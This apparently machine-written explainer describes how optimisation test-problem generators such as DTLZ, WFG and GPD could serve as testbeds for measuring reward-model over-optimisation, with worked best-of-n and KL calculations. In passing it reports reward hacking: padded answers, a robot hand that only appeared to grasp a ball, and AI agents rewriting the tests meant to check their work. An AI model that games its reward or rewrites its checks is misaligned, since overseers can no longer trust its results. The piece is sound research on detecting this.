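# Test-problem generators with known optima as testbeds for reward-model over-optimisation

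## Reward models, Goodhart's law and why a known true objective helps

A reward model is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes a question and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. AI developers train and filter language models so that their answers score highly. The score only approximates what people want, and beyond some point, answers tend to get worse as it rises further. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and they have trouble measuring it because nobody can write what people want as a computable formula.

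Researchers in mathematical optimisation, the study of how to find the best solution under a given score, often work with artificial problems whose best solutions are known in advance. They produce these problems with test-problem generators, which are formulas with adjustable parameters. Such a problem can represent what people want, and a deliberately flawed copy of it can represent the reward model. Researchers can then calculate the harm done by optimising the flawed copy.

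### From human comparisons to a trained model

Most reward models are part of a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) outlines in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of its answers and fit a reward model to those judgements. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

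People usually make these judgements by comparing two answers to the same question and picking the better one, which is much easier than writing a good answer. The pick is only relative, so both answers may be wrong. To turn picks into scores, developers take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number r. They assume the Bradley-Terry model of choice, under which a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Developers then adjust the network to make the picks in the data as probable as possible, with a penalty of −ln(probability) for each pick. The penalty is 0.13 if the network scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. Only the differences between scores affect these probabilities, so the scores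 have no natural zero.

Developers normally restrain the learning step by maximising the score minus a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model in training and the model they started from, the "starting policy". They estimate the divergence by sampling answers from the model in training and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under that model to its probability under the starting policy. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if the model in training often writes things that the starting policy almost never would.

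For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) count such checkers as imperfect stand-ins too, because a lucky guess with invented reasoning passes the same check as a genuine derivation.

### Proxy, true objective and turning point

The true objective, or true reward, is the quantity we want to maximise. The proxy is the imperfect substitute that the optimiser maximises instead. Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy keeps rising while the true objective falls. The turning point is the amount of optimisation at which that fall begins.

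For example, suppose human judges compared answers of 50 to 200 words and usually preferred the longer one because it contained more information. A reward model fitted to those choices may reward length itself, even at lengths the judges never saw. Training against such a model first lengthens the typical answer from 100 words to 300, which helps readers. Past 300 words there is nothing useful left to add, so further training adds padding, and the answers get worse while their scores keep rising.

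Real reward models come close to this. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a language model against a reward model for long-form question answering, and the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word pieces). When they compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, 53% remained, so the effect depends heavily on the task. These results don't prove over-optimisation, which requires a fall in the true objective, and the longer answers may well be better.

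The error can also change sign. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) padded correct answers to school mathematics problems from about 171 words to 477 and checked how often five reward models still ranked them above wrong answers. An older model favoured the padded versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a bias towards length, scored them lower, sometimes below short wrong answers.

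Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. In over-optimisation, the gain on the proxy holds on new questions, as Lambert points out, but the proxy is an imperfect measure of the true objective.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four mechanisms covered by the saying.

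Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy equals the true objective plus random error, because selecting for high proxy values also selects for lucky errors. For example, the applicant with the top exam mark probably had a good day and will do a little worse next time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the size of this shortfall for a normally distributed true reward with independent normal noise. For each point the proxy rises, the expected true reward rises by Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, an answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy has an expected true reward 2 points above average. The expected true reward keeps rising with the proxy, so noise of this kind cannot produce a turning point.

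Extremal Goodhart can make true reward fall. It occurs when the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes, like a wind gauge that reads too low in a gale beyond its design limit. The padded answers above are an example. Gao and colleagues expected this mechanism to explain most of the falls in true reward that they saw.

Causal Goodhart arises when someone changes the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. For example, a teacher who alters the grade book raises marks without teaching students anything. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term only for interventions, not for selection among existing options. Gao and colleagues use it more loosely, applying it even where the optimiser only picks among finished answers. Their example is a reward model that rewards length because informative answers happen to be long.

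Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with its own goals. In the standard story, possibly a legend, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. Gao and colleagues thought the language models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models. Four years later, Wang and colleagues described AI agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work.

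### Best-of-n selection and optimisation pressure

The harm from any of these mechanisms depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the proxy is optimised. Experimenters measure this pressure by the number of samples or evaluations, or by the KL divergence from the starting policy.

The simplest way to apply pressure in measured doses is best-of-n selection. Draw n answers from the starting policy, score them all with the proxy and keep the highest. The language model itself stays as it was, but the answers that survive follow a new distribution, and one can work out how far that lies from the old one. Replace each answer's score by its rank among all possible answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer has a rank spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n has a rank u with density n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected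 answers gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to about 2.5 at n = 31, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000. Optimisation pressure measured this way grows only logarithmically with n.

The derivation assumes that no two samples are alike. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general an upper bound on the divergence. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, however many samples are drawn, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is close for long texts, where the same answer rarely comes up twice. It can be far off in an artificial problem with a few dozen possible solutions, so the experimenter should compute the divergence directly in that case.

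Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in reward, and concluded that KL should not be used to compare optimisation pressure between the two methods.

How the true reward changes as n grows depends on where the proxy errs. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four possibilities: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They state a theorem that best-of-n allows at most one change of direction for any bounded true reward, but a counterexample shows that this is too strong. Suppose the proxy scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the true reward is 1 for scores up to 0.9, 0 from there to 0.9999, 1 again up to 0.9999999, and 0 above that. The average true reward is then 0.90 for a single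 sample, 0.01 at n = 100, 0.99 at n = 100,000 and practically 0 at n = 1 billion. Experiments usually show a single peak, but this is not guaranteed, so someone who stops sampling at the first fall could miss a later rise.

### Several objectives at once

Many test-problem generators produce problems with two or more conflicting objectives, so there is usually no single best solution. Researchers compare solutions by Pareto dominance instead. *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) defines one solution as dominating another if it is no worse on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A solution that no other dominates is Pareto optimal, and the Pareto front is the set of objective values of the Pareto-optimal solutions.

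*A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) illustrates this with predictive models that should have both a low error rate and a small size. Take three such models:

| Model | Error rate | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 40 MB |
| B | 5% | 60 MB |
| C | 3% | 90 MB |

A dominates B because it makes as few errors as B and is smaller. Neither A nor C dominates the other, since C is more accurate and A is smaller. If these are the only candidates, the front consists of (5%, 40 MB) and (3%, 90 MB).

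A solution can be on the front and still be unacceptable. A tiny model that gets nearly everything wrong would also be on the front, since nothing smaller could beat it. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) adds that a Pareto-optimal solution stays Pareto-optimal when more objectives are added, which is true as long as no two solutions tie exactly. An optimiser that minimises only error will therefore pick C, which is on the front but more than twice the size of A.

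### The cost of measuring the true objective

Finding a turning point requires measuring the true objective at many levels of pressure, which is expensive with human judges. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for preference data, delivered over about six weeks, costs around $500,000. The effects are also small compared with the noise. Estimating how often people prefer one model's answers to another's to within 2 percentage points takes about 2,400 comparisons. Doing this at 20 levels of pressure for each of 10 reward models would take about 480,000.

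Cheaper judges also make errors. Singhal and colleagues also trained a model with length as its only reward. It beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the model trained on the real reward model. Each figure has a margin of about 4 points, because they used 500 test questions per task. The judges were themselves language models, which the researchers acknowledged may favour long answers. A second reward model can also serve as a substitute judge. Lambert describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which researchers split their preference data in half, fitted one reward model to each half and trained against only one of them. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on that model no longer carried over to the other. This method catches errors peculiar to one half of the data but misses any that both halves share, such as a preference for confident prose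 among the human judges.

Even unlimited human labels would not reliably measure the true objective, because people can choose outputs that only look right. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. In their own experiments, they used a large reward model in place of human judges, which made labels cheap and kept the objective fixed.

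The true objective of a generated problem is a formula that takes almost no compute to evaluate, at any point and as often as needed. Its best value is also known, so the experimenter can measure how much an optimiser has lost as well as when the loss began. The experimenter also chooses the proxy's error, and whether the results carry over depends largely on that choice. Fein and colleagues could remove much of the reward models' length bias by deleting a single direction from their internal representations. The same method worked less well on the models' bias towards flattery of the user and towards the style of particular language models. An error term written in one line is probably more like the length bias than the other two.

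## How generators fix the best solutions and then make them hard to find

The designer of a test problem chooses the best solutions first and then writes objectives that those solutions optimise. Usually, the designer picks the shape of the Pareto front, splits the variables into some that move a solution along the front and others that move it towards the front, and then distorts the variables so that an optimiser has trouble finding the right values. If the designer can undo each distortion on paper, they can still compute the best solutions however hard the search becomes.

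Optimisers minimise the objectives in all of these problems, so lower values are better. Negating an objective turns it into a reward to maximise.

### Position and distance parameters

Bradstreet, Barone and colleagues (2007), in *Use of the WFG Toolkit and PISA for Comparison of MOEAs*, define the two groups of variables by what happens when one changes. Changing a distance parameter produces a solution that dominates the old one, is dominated by it, or ties with it. Changing a position parameter produces a solution that is better on one objective and worse on another. A variable that can do both is a mixed parameter.

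*Scalable and Customizable Benchmark Problems for Many-Objective Optimization* (Meneghini, Alves and colleagues, 2020) traces the split to ZDT, a suite of six two-objective problems that Eckart Zitzler, Kalyanmoy Deb and Lothar Thiele published in 2000. In ZDT1, the first objective, f₁, is the position parameter x₁. The other 29 variables, all between 0 and 1, set a penalty g = 1 + 9 × (their average), and the second objective is f₂ = g × (1 − √(x₁/g)). At x₁ = 0.25, f₂ is 0.5 if the other variables are all 0, and 4.33 if they are all 0.5. Setting them all to 0 minimises f₂ for any x₁, so the front is the curve f₂ = 1 − √f₁.

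Deb, Thiele, Marco Laumanns and Zitzler then extended the method to any number of objectives in the DTLZ suite. With two objectives, its second problem, DTLZ2, is

f₁ = (1 + g) × cos(πx₁/2)

f₂ = (1 + g) × sin(πx₁/2)

where g is the sum of (xᵢ − 0.5)² over ten distance parameters. If g is 0, the solutions form a quarter of a circle of radius 1. If all ten distance parameters are 0.7, g is 0.4 and the solution lies 40% further from the origin than it has to.

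It is easy to prove that the quarter circle is the front. If a solution has g above 0, resetting its distance parameters to 0.5 shrinks the objectives without changing their ratio, so the new solution dominates the old one. Solutions with g equal to 0 all lie on the circle, where lowering one objective raises the other. The Pareto-optimal solutions are therefore exactly those with every distance parameter at 0.5. This proof requires only that the distance term is never negative and can reach 0 at every position, and most later generators rely on it too.

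DTLZ1 is harder because its g function includes a cosine term that creates 11 local minima for each distance parameter. With the suggested five distance parameters, the problem has 11⁵ − 1 = 161,050 false fronts where an optimiser can get stuck. This difficulty is built into the formula, so a researcher who wants a different kind has to write a new problem.

### The WFG toolkit

Huband, Hingston and colleagues (2006), in *A Review of Multi-objective Test Problems and a Scalable Test Problem Toolkit*, judged many existing test problems poorly constructed. Their toolkit, WFG (Walking Fish Group), lets the designer choose a problem's difficulties separately from its Pareto front.

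The toolkit's fifth problem, WFG5, shows how the parts fit together. With two objectives, it comes down to

f₁ = d + 2 × sin(πp/2)

f₂ = d + 4 × cos(πp/2)

where p and d both run from 0 to 1. The front is the quarter ellipse at d = 0. The optimiser can't set p or d directly. It sets a longer list of inputs, the i-th of which runs from 0 to 2i, so that no two share a scale. As the R code *wfg cmp impl* shows, the program divides each input by its maximum, distorts the result, averages the distorted position parameters to get p, and averages the distorted distance parameters to get d. Other WFG problems use other distortions and other ways of combining the variables, but the last step is always a pair of formulas like these.

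This design lets researchers change one property and hold the rest constant. Bradstreet and colleagues compared NSGA-II and SPEA2, two standard evolutionary algorithms, which recombine and mutate a population of solutions and keep the best. With 20 distance and 4 position parameters, NSGA-II did at least as well as SPEA2 on almost every WFG problem. Raising the number of position parameters to 12 changed little. SPEA2 then did better on WFG6, but a significance test gave a value of 0.182, which is weak evidence for a reversal. Researchers studying over-optimisation would want to run the same kind of experiment on a proxy's error.

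### Search bias

The simplest distortion in the toolkit is polynomial bias, which replaces a variable y between 0 and 1 with y^α. The end points don't move, so the best solutions stay the same, but the bias changes how often a search finds them. Most values move towards 0 if α is above 1 and towards 1 if it is below 1.

WFG1 uses an extreme setting, α = 0.02. The best value of a distance parameter after distortion is 0, but a uniform draw of y gives an average y^0.02 of 0.98. The result falls below 0.5 only if y is below 0.5^50, which has a probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. WFG1 also applies two milder distortions first, which place the best input at 0.35 of its range. With these included, only inputs within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ of that point give a result below 0.5, and the standard 64-bit number format has about 15 values that close to it.

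This difficulty affects any experiment that applies optimisation pressure by sampling. The best of a million uniform draws typically lowers a single distance parameter of WFG1 only to about 0.76. With WFG1 as the true objective and best-of-n as the optimiser, an experimenter would see almost no movement at any practical n, and could easily mistake this for evidence that the proxy is safe to optimise.

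Search bias can also favour one part of the front. DTLZ4 is DTLZ2 with x₁ replaced by x₁^100. A uniform draw of x₁ then lands in the first hundredth of the front 95% of the time and in the second half 0.7% of the time.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Ideal Objective Vector Estimation for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization*, distinguish distance-related bias, position-related bias and a mixture of the two. Their distance-related example has the objectives x₁ + x₂^0.3 and 1 − x₁ + x₂^0.3. About one random solution in 2,150 comes within 0.1 of the best distance, compared with one in 10 without the exponent. In their position-related example, the same exponent makes random solutions rare near both ends of the front. About 0.05% of them fall in the outermost 5% at either end, instead of 10%.

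Real problems also show such effects. Zheng and colleagues drew 10,000 random solutions to a truss design problem and found them crowded towards the middle of the front, with none at its ends. For a knapsack-packing problem, all of the random solutions were far from the front. Search bias is therefore a realistic difficulty, even if a power of 0.02 exaggerates it.

### The deceptive well in WFG5

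A deceptive problem goes further by giving the search a slope that leads away from the best solution. The WFG toolkit does this with a function s(y) that has three settings. A is the location of the best value, B is half the width of the well around it, and C is the value at the two false minima. The toolkit writes the function as a single expression with rounding operations, which simplifies to:

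- s(y) = |y − A| / B, if y is within B of A
- s(y) = 1 − (1 − C) × (A − B − y) / (A − B), if y is below A − B
- s(y) = 1 − (1 − C) × (y − A − B) / (1 − A − B), if y is above A + B

WFG5 applies it to every variable with A = 0.35, B = 0.001 and C = 0.05, which gives these values:

| y | s(y) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 |
| 0.349 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.351 | 1 |
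| 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.05 |

The well runs from 0.349 to 0.351, or 0.2% of the range. Everywhere else, small improving steps lead to one of the two ends. Most points in the well have worse values than the ends, so landing in it is not enough to beat them. Only points within 0.00005 of the centre beat 0.05, and a uniform draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting one.

Deceptiveness differs from proxy error because the search fails even though the objective is accurate at every one of these points. In WFG5, an optimiser that leaves every distance parameter at a false minimum ends up only 0.05 above the front on both objectives, which have ranges of 2 and 4 along it. Someone who measured only this shortfall might conclude that the optimiser had nearly solved the problem, even though it had not found the right value of any distance parameter.

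### Recovering the best inputs

The designer finds the best solutions by running the distortions in reverse. In WFG5, d is 0 only if every distance parameter is at 0.35 of its range. Since the i-th input has a maximum of 2i, its best value is 2i × 0.35, and the R program *WFG5 test function generator* uses these values. With 4 position parameters and 20 distance parameters, inputs 5 to 24 should be 3.5, 4.2, 4.9 and so on up to 16.8. The position parameters can take any values.

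Random values for the position parameters cover the front unevenly. WFG5 distorts these parameters with the same deceptive function, so the end of the front at f₁ = 0 requires all of them to be exactly 0.35 of their range. With all of them at false minima, p is 0.05 and f₁ is 0.16. The R program therefore generates the front by drawing p evenly and putting it directly into the sine and cosine formulas. According to the European Space Agency's documentation, *WFG problem test suite*, only the position parameters are deceptive in WFG9. This makes parts of the front hard to reach but does not lead the search away from the front itself.

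The calculation takes more steps if the variables interact. WFG8 raises each distance parameter to a power that depends on the average of all the variables before it, and measures how far the result is from 0.35. The power is 0.51 if that average is 0.25, 1 if it is 0.5, and 25.5 if it is 0.75. Solving y^power = 0.35 for the distance parameter y gives best values of 0.13, 0.35 and 0.96 respectively. The designer picks the position parameters, solves for the first distance parameter, includes it in the average and moves on to the next. The task is harder for an optimiser, because changing any early variable shifts the best values of all the later distance parameters.

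### The Generalized Position-Distance generator

Meneghini and colleagues proposed their own generator, Generalized Position-Distance (GPD), to make each setting's effect on the geometry easy to see. In its multiplicative form, the vector of objectives is F_p × (1 + g), where F_p is a point on the front and g is a non-negative distance term.

A setting p controls the shape of the front. The program takes a direction from the position parameters and scales it so that the sum of the objectives' p-th powers is 1. With two objectives, the middle of the front is at (0.25, 0.25) for p = 0.5, (0.5, 0.5) for p = 1 and (0.71, 0.71) for p = 2. The designer can also remove parts of the front by forbidding certain directions, and still knows the remaining best solutions because every solution has the same direction as the front point that dominates it.

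To bias the search, GPD can compute each position coordinate as the absolute value of an average over many inputs between −1 and 1, which is usually close to 0. With 14 inputs per average, as in one of Meneghini and colleagues' examples, a coordinate of a random solution exceeds 0.5 about once in a thousand tries. Neighbouring averages share some of their inputs, so the optimiser can't adjust them independently.

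The distance term comes in two versions. The deceptive one has a valley centred at v with half-width r, and adds up the following function over the distance parameters:

- z(x) = 10 − 5 × (v − r − x) / (v − r), to the left of the valley
- z(x) = 5 × (1 + cos(π(x + r − v)/r)), inside the valley
- z(x) = 10 − 5 × (x − v − r) / (1 − v − r), to the right of the valley

The function is 0 at v, 10 at the edges of the valley and 5 at both ends of the range. The preprint omits the 10 from the right-hand formula. As printed, the function would jump from 10 to 0 at the valley's right edge and fall to −5 at x = 1, below its supposed minimum. This must be a mistake, since Meneghini and colleagues describe x = 1 as a local minimum and give 0 as the smallest value. Anyone who copied the formula unchanged would measure optimisers against the wrong optimum. Evaluating the function at 0, v and 1 would catch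 the error.

GPD's false minima are easier to escape than WFG5's, but they worsen the objective values far more. The half-width r varies between 0.01 and 0.04, and the points that beat the false minima make up 1% to 4% of the range. One distance parameter stuck at an end of its range adds 5 to g, which makes every objective six times as large as it should be.

The valley also moves along the front. For the first distance parameter, v is 0.63 in the middle, 0.43 halfway (by angle) to an end, and 0.5 at the end. An optimiser that has found the best distance values for one compromise between the objectives must therefore search again for the next. The designer can calculate v directly from the position parameters.

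The other version of the distance term has a brittle best solution. For each distance parameter x it adds

−cos(40πx) × (a − b) + (a − 1)/2 + e^(−60x) + 0.631

where a = 1/(1 + e^(−20(x − 0.6))) and b = 1/(1 + e^(−20(x − 0.7))). The minimum is at x = 0.6, where the expression is practically 0, but a shift of 0.025 raises it to 0.62 on one side and 0.88 on the other. Between 0.1 and 0.3 it is almost flat, at about 0.13. Meneghini and colleagues added random noise of up to 0.1 in either direction to solutions of both kinds. The solutions at 0.2 hardly changed, while those at 0.6 scattered far from the front. Averaging the formula over that noise gives 0.38 around x = 0.6 and 0.13 around x = 0.2, so the nominally worse solution is better in use.

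This function already contains a proxy and a true objective, although its designers don't describe it that way. If the true objective is the average under noise, then the noise-free value is a proxy whose optimum is the wrong solution, and both can be computed exactly.

### Improbable properties

Other designers of test problems have often criticised these constructions. *Using Well-Understood Single-Objective Functions in Multiobjective Black-Box Optimization Test Suites* (Brockhoff, Tušar and colleagues, 2016) lists three properties that make such problems easy to build but that real problems rarely have: separable variables, best solutions exactly on the boundary of the allowed range, and variables that control only the distance to the front.

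Variables are separable if an optimiser can find the best value of each without regard to the others. In WFG5, a single random draw has a 10⁻⁸⁰ chance of beating the false minimum on all 20 distance parameters. An optimiser that handles them one at a time needs about 10,000 tries for each, or 200,000 in total, which takes a computer seconds. The problem is therefore much easier than it looks for any method that works variable by variable.

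Putting the best solutions on the boundary makes them too easy to find, because many optimisers replace an out-of-range value with the nearest allowed one. In ZDT1, for example, any value below 0 becomes exactly 0, which is the best value. Zheng and colleagues observed something similar when they ran NSGA-II on the published test problem BT3, where it found the best value of one objective without properly exploring the nearby part of the front. The middle of the range, where DTLZ2 has its best values, is also a poor place for the optimum, because methods that average two solutions drift towards it. Bradstreet and colleagues recommend shifting the optimum away from both the boundary and the middle, and several of the WFG problems have it at 0.35.

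Pure distance parameters are the most serious of the three for studying proxies. Improving one improves every objective, or at least worsens none. Optimising a proxy that covers only some of the objectives will therefore still move these variables in the right direction, so a testbed that consists mostly of them will make incomplete proxies look safer than they are. Brockhoff and colleagues point out that engineers usually write their objectives separately, for example the cost and the performance of a new product. That procedure would not by itself produce a variable that always improves or worsens both together.

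This criticism applies only partly to WFG8 and GPD, because changing a position parameter in these problems also changes the distance. But the designer still fixes the front first, and the distance parameters affect only the distance, so Brockhoff and colleagues' objection to the method still applies.

Cheng, Li and colleagues point out in *Benchmark Functions for CEC'2018 Competition on Many-Objective Optimization* that in most DTLZ and WFG problems, all the objectives but one can reach their best values at the same time. For example, DTLZ2 with three objectives has solutions at (0, 0, 1), where the first two objectives are as low as they can go. Those two don't conflict, so dropping the third shrinks the whole front to a single point. Real objectives rarely behave this way, and an experimenter who builds a proxy by dropping an objective should check for this first.

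The best solutions are not always known. Cheng and colleagues report that DTLZ5, DTLZ6 and WFG3, whose fronts should be simple curves, have additional parts when there are more than four objectives. Meneghini and colleagues note that DTLZ8 and DTLZ9 came without a solution set.

### More realistic generators

Brockhoff and colleagues responded with bbob-biobj, a suite of 55 two-objective problems, and an extended version with 92. Each problem pairs two functions from bbob, an established single-objective suite. The 55 problems are all the possible pairs of ten bbob functions, including each function paired with itself. Some of the functions have many local minima, and some are thousands of times more sensitive in some directions than in others. A designer can make a function non-separable by rotating the coordinates, so that every original variable affects several of the new ones.

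The drawback is that the front no longer has a formula. Only its two ends are known exactly, from the minimum of each function. Brockhoff and colleagues therefore ran many algorithms and published the largest hypervolume that any of them reached. Hypervolume is the area of objective space that a set of solutions dominates, up to a fixed reference point. They see an advantage in having no formula for the front, because researchers can learn what sort of fronts arise when realistic objectives are combined. For measuring over-optimisation, the loss is moderate. The true objectives are still formulas, so a turning point would show up as clearly as before. But results can be compared only with the best found so far, rather than the best possible, which may understate how much an optimiser has lost.

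A reward model returns one number, so a single-objective generator is the closer match. *A Generalized and Configurable Benchmark Generator for Continuous Unconstrained Numerical Optimization* (Gandomi, Omidvar and colleagues, 2023) presents one called GNBG. It builds its landscape from several basins, each with its own centre, lowest value, steepness and rotation. The objective at any point is the lowest of the basins' values there, so the best solution is the centre of the deepest basin.

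The widths and depths of the basins can make a problem deceptive. Suppose x runs from −100 to 100, and the objective, to be minimised, is the smaller of 10 × |x − 60| and 5 + 0.1 × |x + 20|. The best value is 0, at x = 60, but its basin is only 2.6 wide. From almost anywhere else, downhill steps lead to x = −20, where the value is 5. An experimenter can widen the narrow basin or deepen the false one by changing one number. In problems with several variables, the experimenter can also rotate the basins so that optimising one variable at a time fails.

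The newest of these generators, *BONO-Bench* (Schäpermeier and Kerschke, 2026), is meant to combine realistic objectives with a known front. Schäpermeier and Kerschke accept the criticism of fronts chosen in advance. They also fault bbob-biobj because nobody can control the properties of its combined problems or guarantee how close an estimated front is to the real one. They build both objectives from convex-quadratic functions, which are smooth bowls that may be stretched and tilted.

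For two bowl-shaped functions f₁ and f₂, the best compromises are the points that minimise the weighted average (1 − t) × f₁ + t × f₂ for t from 0 to 1, and each point has an exact formula. Suppose the first bowl is round and centred at (0, 0), and the second is centred at (2, 2) and is nine times as steep in the second direction as in the first. The equal-weight compromise is then (1, 1.8). The best compromises lie on a curve that bends between the two centres, and neither variable controls only the distance to that curve.

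In the harder problems, each objective at any point is the lowest value among up to 500 bowl-shaped functions. Pairing one bowl from each objective gives up to 250,000 pairs, each with its own small front, and the true front consists of the parts that no other pair dominates. The program starts with the ends of each small front and calculates how much hypervolume could be missing between them. It then repeatedly splits the segment with the largest possible error and discards segments that other solutions dominate, until the total possible error is below a limit set by the user. This guarantees the front's accuracy even when the problem has hundreds of local minima.

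The suite has 20 problem classes. Seven have a single minimum per objective, seven have many minima arranged around an overall trend, and six have many minima with no trend. The generator handles only two objectives. It can also round the objective values into steps, so that the optimiser cannot detect small improvements, much as a human judge who grades answers from 1 to 5 would miss them.

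## A generated objective with an added error of known shape

A generator's difficulty settings do not produce over-optimisation by themselves, because they shape a single landscape that the optimiser evaluates accurately. An experimenter who uses a generated problem as the true objective still has to add a proxy that differs from it somewhere.

The one-variable deceptive problem in the previous section, where lower values are better, shows how deception differs from over-optimisation. A search that starts at x = 50, where the value is 12, ends in the false minimum of 5 at x = −20. It misses the optimum at x = 60, but every step improves the true objective. Running the search longer does not worsen the result, as long as it keeps the best solution found.

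If this function is the proxy and the true objective adds a penalty of 20 wherever x is below 0, the search takes the same steps and the proxy still improves from 12 to 5. The true objective improves from 12 to 7 by x = 0, jumps to 27 just below 0, and ends at 25, about twice its starting value.

No published study appears to have used WFG or GPD problems with an added proxy in this way. The construction is a proposal, and this section's figures for it come from formulas, not experiments.

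### A narrow exploit

The simplest useful error is a small set of worthless solutions that score higher on the proxy than all others. From here on, higher values are better. Suppose a fraction p = 0.001 of solutions are exploits, with a proxy value of 2 and a true value of 0. For the rest, the proxy equals the true value, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

Best-of-n selection returns an honest solution only if all n draws are honest, which has probability (1 − p)^n. The best of n honest draws has an average value of n/(n + 1). If there is any exploit among the draws, it wins and the true value is 0. The expected true value is therefore

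(1 − p)^n × n/(n + 1).

| n | Average proxy value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.900 |
| 31 | 1.00 | 0.939 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 0.896 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.367 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 0.000 |

One more draw helps as long as n × (n + 2) is below (1 − p)/p, which is 999 here. The turning point is therefore at n = 31, and in general it is close to 1/√p. By about n = 690, the selected solution is no better on average than a single random draw. If exploits are a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, the turning point comes only about 32 times later, at n = 1,000.

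In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate a proxy's breaking point in advance, and they call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. The designer of a generated problem can locate it because they chose p. At n = 31, where further sampling starts to do harm, 97% of batches contain no exploit, so nearly every batch looks fine to someone who sees only proxy scores. A 95% chance of drawing at least one exploit requires about 3,000 samples.

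### Making the exploit from a generator's well

The deceptive wells in WFG5 and GPD are narrow regions with unusually good values, and an exploit must have the same properties. The designer can add such a well to the proxy and leave the true objective unchanged.

Each solution has two variables, x and y, both between 0 and 1. The well covers the values of y within a half-width r of its centre v. Outside the well, the true value and the proxy are both x. Inside it, the true value is 0 and the proxy is 1 + cos(π(y − v)/r), which is the curve Meneghini and colleagues use for their valley, turned upside down and rescaled. This proxy rises from 0 at the edges of the well to 2 at its centre. It exceeds 1, the highest value outside the well, in the middle half of the well, so p in the formula above is roughly r. With the half-widths that GPD uses, the turning point comes early, after about 10 samples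 for r = 0.01 and about 5 for r = 0.04. A half-width of 0.001 approximately reproduces the table.

The designer can also require several variables to be in their wells at once. This means changing the GPD formula, which sums the wells. If the exploit is the whole box where S variables are all in their wells, its probability is (2r)^S. With r = 0.01 and three variables, that is 8 in a million, and the turning point moves to about n = 350.

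A narrow well in the true objective makes the optimiser's result worse because the best solution is hard to find, whereas a narrow well in the proxy protects the true value because the exploit is hard to find. This protection varies by optimiser. A search that takes small steps and accepts only improvements will seldom enter the well, because the proxy drops to 0 at the edges, but best-of-n will eventually land in the middle. An experimenter who compared the two methods on this problem might conclude that local search is safer in general, when the result depends on the shape of the well's edges.

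### The same exploit under a KL penalty

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the solutions, so the true values in the table would be the same if the exploits scored 1.1 or 2 million instead of 2. Training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the scores, because a higher score can offset the penalty for a larger divergence.

The policy that maximises the expected proxy minus β times the KL divergence gives each solution its starting probability multiplied by e^(proxy/β), rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. For the original exploit with a score of 2, lowering β from 1 to 0.33 raises the expected true value from 0.58 to 0.68. The value then falls to 0.46 at β = 0.2 and to practically 0 at β = 0.1. The peak of 0.68 is far below the 0.94 that best-of-n reaches on the same problem. If the exploits score 1.1, the penalised policy's expected true value peaks at 0.88.

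The penalty fails here because moving all the probability onto the exploits produces a fixed divergence of ln(1/p), or 6.9, while the gain from doing so grows with the exploits' score. A designer should therefore set the width and height of an exploit separately, and expect the height to matter only for optimisers that use the size of the score.

### Independent Gaussian error

An error of a different shape can make a proxy far less accurate on a typical solution without doing such damage. Suppose the true value is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy adds independent normal noise, also with variance 1, so that the proxy's standard deviation is √2. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest proxy value among 100 solutions averages 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. The true value of that top-scoring solution averages half as much, 1.77, as the formula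 of Gao and colleagues predicts. With 10,000 solutions, the two averages are 5.45 and 2.72.

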